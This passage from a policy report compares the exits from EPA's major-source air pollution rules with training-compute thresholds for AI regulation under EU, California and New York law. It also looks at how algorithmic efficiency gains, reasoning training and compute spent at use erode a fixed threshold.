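The upper figure is close to the maximum. A plant can reach 25 tons without passing 10 tons of any one pollutant only if it emits at least three pollutants in substantial amounts, and a plant running exactly at the threshold would risk falling back under the strict standards after one bad month. EPA assumed that plants would stay 25 per cent below the threshold. At 18.75 tons each, the 18 plants would emit 338 tons in total, a rise of about 84 per cent.

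| | EPA's model | Houston estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible plants | 1,614 | 18 |
| Share that raise emissions | 1 in 13 | All |
| Rise at each of those plants | About 7 tons a year | 5 to 15 tons a year |

The two estimates differ mainly on how many plants would emit more, and much less on how much each would add. If EPA's rates held around Houston, one or two of the 18 plants would emit more and the total would rise by about 10 tons, not 90 or 267. However, two-thirds of the Houston plants are in chemical manufacturing, so a rate drawn from all industries may be too low for them. The outcome also depends a good deal on permit writers. According to E&E News' *How EPA rollbacks evade 1994 environmental justice order*, EPA expected individual regulators to keep emissions in check as they rewrote permits, and business groups dismissed predictions of higher emissions as "entirely misplaced".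 Comparing measured emissions at the 200 or so plants before and after they left would resolve more of this disagreement than either model, but none of these sources contains such a comparison.

Neither estimate converts tons into illness, and tons are a poor guide to it because the 25-ton threshold adds up pollutants of very different toxicity. Half a ton of extra mercury would use up only 2 per cent of the threshold. One commenter on the 2024 rule warned that combined limits would hide dangerous increases in substances that plants emit only in tiny amounts.

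### The case for an attainable exit

Under "once in, always in", a plant that cut its emissions from 12 tons to 9 gained nothing from the rules, because it still had the same duties under its standard. Sponsors of the 2025 resolution emphasized this problem. The Office of Senator John Curtis argued that the 2024 rule "shut the door on progress" by treating companies the same however much they invested in cleaner production. A House supporter, quoted in the Congressional Record (2025), said the rule brought back "once in, always in". These complaints fit the 1995 policy better than the 2024 rule, which held plants only to the standards tied to the seven persistent pollutants, but they were fair for plants under one of those standards.

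EPA made the same argument in 2020, saying that a firm that wants to become an area source has an extra reason to develop cleaner inks and coatings, or to replace an old boiler with one that also burns less fuel. The agency estimated that plants emitting between 75 and 125 per cent of the thresholds might cut 183 tons a year to become area sources, about a fifth of the smallest increase in emissions it modelled at plants already well below the thresholds.

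The 69 actual cases give the argument more support. Three were plants with boilers or other fuel-burning equipment that had been above the thresholds, and they cut 78.8 tons a year in getting below them, about four times what the one coating plant might add. It is unclear whether the exit caused those cuts. Four of the six fuel-burning plants in the group had stopped burning coal or shut down boilers, and a company can have other reasons for doing that, such as the price of gas.

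The argument is sound for a plant above the threshold, which has to cut its emissions before it can leave the standard. A plant that the standard has already brought down to 2 tons can leave without cutting any further. A rule that rewarded only new cuts would have to distinguish between the two, and the 2023 proposal partly did this by letting plants leave as long as they did not raise their emissions again.

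The 2023 proposal would also have reduced the savings from reclassification. EPA estimated the net saving at $90.6 million a year, or about $35,000 a plant, counting only the labour that plants would no longer spend on monitoring, record-keeping and reporting. Under the proposal's most direct route, a plant would have had to keep its existing controls and the monitoring, records and reports that went with them.

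## Training compute as a trigger for regulating AI models

Once a developer has spent 2 × 10^25 operations on an AI model, it can't reduce that total. It therefore can't temporarily lower the figure, as a factory can by cutting its emissions for a year or a bank can by shrinking its balance sheet for a day in December. A developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold has to plan a smaller training run, stop early, or do some of the work with operations that the law doesn't count.

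### How capability follows compute

Regulators chose to count operations because of *scaling laws*. Researchers train a family of models of different sizes and plot the models' errors against the compute used. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defines the error, or *loss*, as the amount by which a model's predictions are wrong, and notes that loss measured on data outside the training set shows how well the model has generalised from its training. A common form of the curve is

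loss = L₀ + k × C^(−a)

where C is training compute and L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes. The constants k and a come from fitting the curve to results for one training method and one kind of data. Because a is small, the error falls slowly. The table uses an illustrative value of 0.1 for a. It shows only the part of the error that compute can remove, set at 100 for a model trained with exactly 10^25 operations.

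| Training compute | Removable error |
| --- | --- |
| 10^26 | 79 |
| 10^25 | 100 |
| 9 × 10^24 | 101 |
| 5 × 10^24 | 107 |
| 10^24 | 126 |

If the method and data stay the same, training with less compute produces a weaker model, and in this sense compute causes capability. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give this as a reason why compute thresholds are hard to evade. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on one benchmark without changing much else, but cutting the training compute also makes the model less capable. A company that planned a run of 10^25 operations and uses 10^24 instead really has lowered the hazard, much as the water-treatment works did when it halved its chlorine.

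But a company that needs only a small cut in compute gives up very little performance. Going from 1.1 × 10^25 operations to 9.9 × 10^24, a cut of 10 per cent, raises the removable error on this curve by about 1 per cent. By the break-even test for firms that leave a rule, such a cut lowers the risk only if the tests and security measures the firm avoids would have achieved almost nothing. The 1 per cent is a rough guide at best, because a model's error doesn't measure how dangerous it is.

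Loss also predicts particular abilities poorly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which hides gradual progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that all-or-nothing results are often the ones people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. If a dangerous ability emerged similarly, a 10 per cent cut in compute could remove it or leave it intact. The developer would have to test the model to find out, but staying below the threshold would exempt it from the duty to test.

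Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through three imperfect correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and on how well society can defend itself, neither of which can be measured from the model itself.

### Estimating the total and checking it

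The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to work out their training compute. One uses the hardware:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved

The other works for many large language models and uses the design:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

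Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments that the model processes. For each token, training uses every parameter in about six operations, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model. Training a model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9.9 × 10^24 operations. This takes about 23 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations a second.

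A developer has to settle the quantities that determine training compute before it reserves chips, so it knows roughly what the total will be. The European Commission expects an estimate before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer has to keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in use, because later training adds to it.

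The Commission accepts estimates that are within 30 per cent, in the developer's best judgement. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. That tolerance is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but it is much larger than the cut in compute that a developer close to the threshold would need to get below it.

Outsiders can check afterwards how much compute a training run used. According to Heim and Koessler, a company that rents out chips can confirm a customer's usage without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, agrees that billing and hardware records are good enough for this today. But each provider's records cover only its own chips, so they miss chips that a developer owns and can't give the total for a run split among several providers. Ansari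 also found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. The EU has since gained stronger powers to demand information. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that from 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, and that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

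### Which operations count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, training compute generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the training of any existing model whose weights (parameters) the developer built into the new one. Compute used to generate private synthetic data (training examples written by an AI model) also counts, even for examples the developer discards.

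The guidelines exclude safety testing, failed experiments and research that only taught the staff something from the compute total. A developer can therefore use any amount of compute to search for a more efficient training method, and only the run that uses the method counts towards the total. This makes sense if the aim is to describe one model, but it means the law does not count the main work a developer does to get more capability from fewer operations.

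In distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. It does count the compute used to generate private examples with the teacher for the student, which is usually far less. The rule is less clear when one company owns both models. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as further development of the same model, and they list distillation among the techniques that make the boundary between models hard to draw. A company's own student might therefore inherit the teacher's duties, while a student trained by a different company would not.

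As a rough criterion, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and another adds 2 × 10^24 operations of further training. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the threshold. But the first company stayed below the threshold, and the second used only 22 per cent of the original compute, so on this criterion neither has the extra duties. The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third at present and says it may change its approach.

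California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition does not mention distillation or synthetic data. On a plain reading, the total excludes the compute used to train the teacher, because the student is a new model, not a modified copy of the teacher. The law also applies only to a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so two companies that divide the work as in the example above could both fall outside it.

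New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The earlier text explicitly covered some distilled models, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes, but the amendment published by the New York State Senate repealed and replaced the article containing that text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law covers the same models as California's.

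The US federal government had a compute threshold before any of these laws took effect. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it on taking office in 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found it unclear whether the order counted fine-tuning.

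| Rule | Threshold | Counted besides the main training run | Teacher's own training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | 10^25 | Fine-tuning, private synthetic data, training of reused weights | Excluded |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Not mentioned |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | As in California | As in California |
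| US executive order of 2023, revoked | 10^26 | Unclear | Not mentioned |

None of these rules counts the compute that a finished model uses to answer its users. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can make up for roughly 100 times less training compute, within limits. A developer who shifts compute from training to answering can therefore lower a model's training compute while keeping much of its hazard. The extra compute makes every answer more expensive, which is a much greater obstacle to serving millions of people than to getting a few very good answers.

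### How legislators arrived at 10^25 and 10^26

Regulators set the compute thresholds by reference to existing models, whereas the FAA's drone task force derived its weight threshold from a specific harm, a blow of 80 joules to the head. Heim and Koessler (2024) placed the frontier at between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The US order set its threshold above every known model in order to catch future ones, while the EU set its threshold low enough to include the leading models of the day. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the legal test changes as those models improve.

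The Commission has published more of its reasoning for a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, above which it generally considers a model to be general-purpose. It estimated the training compute of eight models with about a billion parameters each, and the estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. It had proposed a different figure during its public consultation, but changed it after removing models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research. This is a careful way to estimate the typical training compute of a commercial model, but it doesn't show whether such a model could hurt anyone.

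A threshold derived from harm would need several more steps. California's law offers a starting point, since it defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Researchers would then need to establish which abilities make such an incident materially more likely, and how much compute a model needs to acquire them with the best available methods. The law does not link its threshold of 10^26 operations to its definition of catastrophic risk in this way. Heim and Koessler think the risk at each level of compute is too uncertain to say exactly where a line belongs. Even a good answer would hold only for the training methods of its time, whereas an impact at the FAA's 80 joules will do the same damage in 20 years as it does now.

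The US order set one threshold for a particular kind of hazard, 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genetic codes. That is a thousandth of the general figure. The chemical list similarly sets a separate quantity for each substance. Heim and Koessler were unsure that the biological threshold made sense, since there is little research on scaling laws for such models and data quality matters more for them. Specialised biological tools also need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a low threshold would catch many more developers.

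### What a developer avoids by staying below

In the EU, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. An open-source developer takes on more new duties at this threshold than a commercial one, because it also loses an exemption from documentation duties that otherwise apply to all general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission has not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models and points developers to a code of practice instead.

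These duties are less automatic than those in the chemical programme. A developer above the line can try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a dangerous model safe. This follows the distinction between hazard and risk. A developer that gets under 10^25 avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still designate its model if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the line.

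California's duties for AI developers depend on revenue as well as training compute. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments in the release report, and regularly send the state their assessments of the models they use internally. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York adopted the same revenue test, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

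The safety lost when a developer stays below the compute threshold depends on which safeguards it would adopt anyway. The California legislature found that the major developers already publish safety plans voluntarily, though it added that their reporting is not always consistent or sufficient. The gap between required and voluntary safeguards is probably small for those companies, but it could be large for a smaller company that has never run safety tests and may have more reason to avoid the cost.

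### Models above the line, and models just below it

Heim and Koessler found that, of the models available in the EU in July 2024, only Inflection-2 had officially reported training compute above 10^25 operations, though outside estimates put a few others, including GPT-4, above that level. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 such models as of 30 December 2024, with none known to exceed 10^26. Those counts are old for a field in which the compute used for leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that pace continued for two years, the frontier rose from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in 2024 to roughly 1.6 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 in 2026. California's threshold of 10^26, which was above every known model when the legislature began work on it, would then be below the frontier.

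Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, wrote in 2024 that the EU's threshold encourages companies to get models under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Pistillo and Villalobos also describe what developers might do. These are arguments about incentives, not reports of a developer deliberately limiting a model to stay under the threshold.

Counting the models just below 10^25 would be unlikely to show whether developers are deliberately staying under the threshold. If the 20 or so models above 10^25 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale up to 10^26, and models just below the line were equally common, about one would fall between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 by chance. Finding three there would be weak evidence of bunching. Errors of 30 per cent in the compute estimates could also scatter a real cluster well outside that range. Kleven and Waseem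 could detect bunching in Pakistan because they had millions of tax returns.

The incentive to stop just below the threshold also differs between developers. The leading companies, like the warehouse whose customers wanted 150 tonnes, do better by crossing the threshold and paying to comply. A company whose best plan calls for 1.1 × 10^25 operations loses little by cutting it to 9.9 × 10^24. Its planning documents from before the training run would be better evidence than the final total, because they would show whether and why it had cut back a larger plan.

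### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and defend using it only to decide which models deserve attention. The safeguards each model needs would then depend on evaluations of what it can do. They compare this approach with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Other metrics track the danger better, but nobody can test a model's abilities before training it or count its users before releasing it. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and act on the estimate, for instance by securing its computers against theft.

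Heim and Koessler also value compute as a measure because it tracks cost. They estimated that the chips alone would cost about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, so the duties would fall on companies that can afford them. This protection weakens over time, because the computation that a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years. They therefore see a reason to raise a threshold as cheaper chips let smaller companies cross it, and a reason to lower it as better algorithms let developers train more capable models below it.

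Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Heim and Koessler summarise it, she doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her point that many improvements raise a model's performance greatly without adding to its training compute, so the thresholds don't account for them. Heim and Koessler reply that her paper gives too little weight to the difference between using a threshold as an initial filter and using it as the final judgment on a model.

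That reply covers only one of the two errors a filter can make, flagging a harmless model. Someone then evaluates the model, and the developer can drop the precautions it turns out not to need. But nobody has to evaluate a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, so the later, better tests never begin. The EU can partly close this gap by designating such models itself, but only if the Commission or its scientific advisers notice them.

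Heim and Koessler also distinguish deliberate circumvention from algorithmic progress, which they regard as a natural development. As with the 249-gram drones, a company's motive matters for judging its conduct but not the hazard.

Developments since 2024 support Hooker on at least one point. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total and at most about 14 per cent in large models. They expected pre-training to remain critical and any change in the link between compute and risk to be gradual. The shift towards post-training that Bengio and colleagues reported has weakened the case for that advice. The EU and California both count post-training compute, which now looks like the better choice, though counting it doesn't help much if a small amount makes a model much more capable.

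Legislators have sided with Heim and Koessler on the practical question. California kept compute as its trigger, and its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The law lists what the department must consider, including how simple the definition is, whether outsiders can verify it and whether developers can tell before training that it applies to them. The list does not include how well the definition separates dangerous models from safe ones.

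## How better algorithms undercut a fixed compute threshold

That omission matters more each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with fewer operations while the statutory threshold stays at 10^26. The firm in the first section that halved its compute without losing capability is an ordinary case. How quickly a fixed threshold becomes less effective depends on how fast these savings accumulate, which researchers have tried to measure.

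### Effective compute

Write C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency. (In h(M, A), the letter A covered every input apart from the metric. Here it covers only this one.) Effective compute is

E = A × C

A has no natural unit, so researchers set it to 1 for the methods of a reference year and measure how much less compute a later method needs to reach the same capability. For the firm that halved its compute, A rose from 1 to 2.

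The name "algorithmic efficiency" is a little misleading, since better training data also raises A. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, suggests in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that data may account for most of the gain. Gains from either source undercut a fixed compute threshold in the same way.

The idea goes back to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, combining a 300,000-fold increase in actual operations with a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They were unsure how well the 25-fold figure represented AI in general.

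One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of capability, find the models that have reached it, and see how fast the compute they needed has fallen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that choosing an easy or a difficult level could change the estimated pace about tenfold. Old methods can reach an easy level with some extra compute, so new methods seem to save little, but old methods might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard level. The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once, which uses more of the data but depends on the equation being right.

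### Three estimates of the yearly gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the second approach with about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law in which error falls as the model and its training data grow, and let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

loss = L₀ + p / (N × e^(g₁t))^α + q / (D × e^(g₂t))^β

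N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years, while g₁ and g₂ are the yearly rates at which parameters and tokens become more useful. The remaining letters are constants. In most versions of the fit they set L₀ to zero, because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so multiplying the two exponentials gives A = e^((g₁+g₂)t). They found that A doubles every 8.4 months, which is 2.7-fold growth a year, usually rounded to three. Their 95 per cent interval for the doubling time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, means growth of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold a year.

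This figure covers only pre-training. It also assumes that every developer's methods are equally good at any given date, which is false. In Epoch AI's essay, one of the paper's co-authors acknowledges a critic's claim that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability by test results instead of prediction error. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale, and then fitted

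capability = k × ln C + b

where b stands for the quality of a developer's methods. To find k, they looked at families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. They then worked out b for each leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Only three model families had enough data, all of them from Meta's Llama series and with four models each. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and an algorithmic gain of a factor of 4 a year. Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of 20, because when extra compute appears to add little capability, the method attributes more of the observed progress to algorithms. Including statistical error, the range runs from 1, which means no gain, to 50.

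The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper estimates how fast the compute needed to match a given capability falls once some model has reached it. For each of twelve score levels on a general index of ability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median line shows the required compute falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of nine of the lines shows it falling 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

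The average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, which fell 30,000-fold a year. Leaving that level out and keeping the other weights brings the average down to about 25. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the 2025 benchmark paper, objected to the method in the comments. He said that recent models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models owe some of their scores to extra computation at the time of use. He still agreed that three is too low for catching up. For one particular score level, MIRI's author predicted a 20-fold fall in the year to 29 September 2026, while Shah, using the same data, predicted a fall of about 13-fold.

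| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of leading models, leaving out distilled ones | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Least compute at each score level, with distilled models included | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 |
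| Epoch AI | The author's judgement of the literature, all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the estimates measure different things. The last two include post-training, which has improved quickly lately, and the first does not. MIRI also counts the advantages a later developer has, such as knowing that a result is possible, copying published methods, and training on the outputs of the model it is trying to match.

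A regulator worried that an unregulated firm will reproduce a known dangerous ability needs to know how fast the compute required to match that ability is falling. Estimates of this rate are also the least reliable estimates of algorithmic progress.

### What three years do to 10^25

Suppose that in some starting year, training a model to a given capability takes 10^25 operations. If algorithmic efficiency, A, grows by a constant factor every year, the compute needed falls by the same factor every year. The last column shows how many days the training would take on one Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed. For the original model, that is about 234,000 days.

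| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Chip-days after three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 8,700 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1,080 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 57 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 1.1 |

Even the top two rows show a serious problem for a fixed threshold. In the bottom row, one chip would need 26 hours to produce a model that originally took 10,000 chips more than three weeks. A reduction that large is a reason to doubt the rate, at least over three years.

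Some direct comparisons support fast gains over short periods. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on a general knowledge test. Using that test to compare pre-training compute across OpenAI's models gives a two- to fivefold gain a year. MIRI's comparison uses two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute and scored higher. That is equivalent to a 40-fold saving a year, though developers are unlikely to repeat it every seven months.

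Extrapolating over many years is much riskier. The trend in the 2024 paper implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, yet Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also found no compelling evidence that an extremely small model trained with every modern improvement can match a much larger one.

One reason may be that some improvements work best at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs in small training runs. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was about six times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating both designs' results to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. That estimate could be badly wrong, because the largest experiments used only about 10^18 operations,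 five orders of magnitude fewer. If the pattern holds, the compute needed for a fixed capability should fall more slowly once it has become small, which would be another reason the lower rows of the table overstate the decay.

### Reasoning training

In E = A × C, every operation in C counts the same, but in practice some kinds of training add far more capability per operation than others. In *reasoning training*, a form of post-training, a developer rewards a model for working through problems step by step and reaching correct answers.

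In a joint article, Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compare two OpenAI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and the reasoning model o1, at its high setting, scored 77 per cent. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they scored 50 and 95 per cent. The article's writers estimate that o1's extra training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. They also say that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. This agrees with the scaling curve in the previous section, on which 10 per cent more compute removes about 1 per cent of the removable error.

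OpenAI has not confirmed how much compute either model took, or even that it built o1 from GPT-4o, so the 10 per cent is Epoch AI's best guess. Some of the improvement also came from o1 using more computation on each answer. A better-documented example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning, using about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent.

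A developer with a model at 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore add 10 per cent more operations in reasoning training and finish at 9.9 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold even though the law counts every added operation. Estimates listed in Epoch AI's essay suggest that early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the compute to get the same scores on tests like these. The EU's and California's thresholds also differ by a factor of ten.

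Reasoning training may not keep adding so much capability for so little compute. The joint article reported that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training. At that pace, reasoning training would go from using a tenth as much compute as pre-training to using an equal amount within half a year, and a developer could no longer fit it into the last few per cent below a threshold. Even then, a model that has had a large amount of reasoning training may be much more capable than one that used the same total compute without any.

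### Computation that moves from training to use

The threshold does not count compute spent when a model is used. Spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute (see the previous section). According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the tradeoff extends further in mathematics and coding, where increasing compute in use by five to six orders of magnitude replaces three to four orders of magnitude in training. In most other tasks, the gains level off after the first two or three orders of magnitude.

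Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, that would normally use about 10^11 operations to answer a request. At their conversion rate, using 10^14 instead would give it the performance of a model trained with 10^26. (They print 10^15 but treat it as three orders of magnitude above 10^11, when it is four. If the gains level off as they say, the result is the same.) They recommend converting the extra compute at this rate and adding it to the training total.

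How much this matters depends on the cost of getting answers from a model. MIRI's author leaves the cost of running a model out of the estimates because it is small compared with the budgets of people who would misuse one, and cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah accepts that at such prices the computation would hardly matter to somebody planning a catastrophe. But he thinks the most useful comparison is with valuable work at the edge of what models can do, where the cost of an answer does matter. The newer Alibaba model, for example, took a tenth of the older one's training compute but costs more to run, because it writes many more tokens to reach an answer. Part of its gain in A came from shifting costs from the developer's training budget to the model's users.

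A rule meant to prevent rare disasters should focus most on small groups, for whom that cost is minor. Regulators could in principle monitor use instead of training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty ways to do so and finds that companies already sell the underlying technology for fifteen. None of the twenty would be enough against a well-equipped state running the model itself.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

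OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. It has not published the training compute of either, but outside estimates put GPT-5's total below GPT-4.5's. On the capability scale in the 2025 benchmark paper, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

The paper's equation can be used to estimate the size of that step. With k at 0.168, scaling up GPT-4.5 by its own recipe to match GPT-5's score would have taken about 28 times its compute, or e^(0.56/0.168). The lowest and highest values of k give 106 and 16 times. The estimate is rough because the values of k come from Llama models and GPT-5's score includes the benefit of thinking for longer. Still, with any of the three values, A would have risen far more in six months than a yearly gain of 3 or 6 times allows. The saving may be smaller than it looks if the larger model helped to train the smaller one.

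OpenAI had good commercial reasons, unrelated to any threshold, for choosing a smaller run. Reasoning training offered more capability per operation than further pre-training, and smaller models are faster and cheaper to run, which matters to a company with hundreds of millions of users. Penalties for evasion do not affect such a choice, so it is more awkward for regulators than deliberate avoidance would be.

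A commenter on MIRI's post put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10^26 operations. If that is right, a more capable successor that used less than half as much compute would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, which covers GPT-4.5. The successor would need to use less than a twentieth as much to fall below the EU's threshold.

### Danger at a fixed level and danger at the frontier

Whether better algorithms defeat a compute threshold depends on what the threshold is meant to catch. Some dangers arise at a fixed level of ability. A model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen is dangerous whenever it is trained, unless society's defences have improved. The compute needed to build such a model falls every year, so at some point a developer can build one below the threshold.

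In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments would first have to lower the threshold as the compute needed for a given capability fell. If it kept falling until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, he thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after about five years one H100 chip running for a month could reach a capability that originally took 10^25 operations. With a threefold gain each year, it would take about eight years. Both figures assume that the trend continues at very small scales, where the evidence for it is weakest.

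Other dangers come from the most advanced models. Nobody knows what these models will be able to do until they are built, and society has had no time to prepare for their new abilities. The EU's legal test reflects this concern by comparing a model with the most advanced ones. Better algorithms weaken the threshold much less for these dangers, because the companies with the most compute use them too.

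Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of a rise in A. The *access effect* is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, so a small company can build last year's best model. The *performance effect* is that each developer reaches a higher level with the compute it already has, so a large company can build something better than that model.

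If a leader trains with 10^26 operations and a follower stays just below 10^25, the leader always has about ten times the follower's effective compute when both use the same methods. As algorithms improve, the follower reaches the leader's original level after ln 10 / ln G years, where G is the factor by which they multiply effective compute each year. That takes 25 months if G is 3, 15 months if G is 6, 10 months if G is 16 and 7 months if G is 60.

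During this delay the threshold is useful even against a fixed danger. The leader has to test its model, so the authorities can learn that a dangerous ability exists before a developer with no such duty acquires it. Seven months leaves little time to prepare, but two years may be enough to do something useful. MIRI's rates and the 2024 paper's therefore have quite different practical consequences, even though both imply that a fixed threshold decays.

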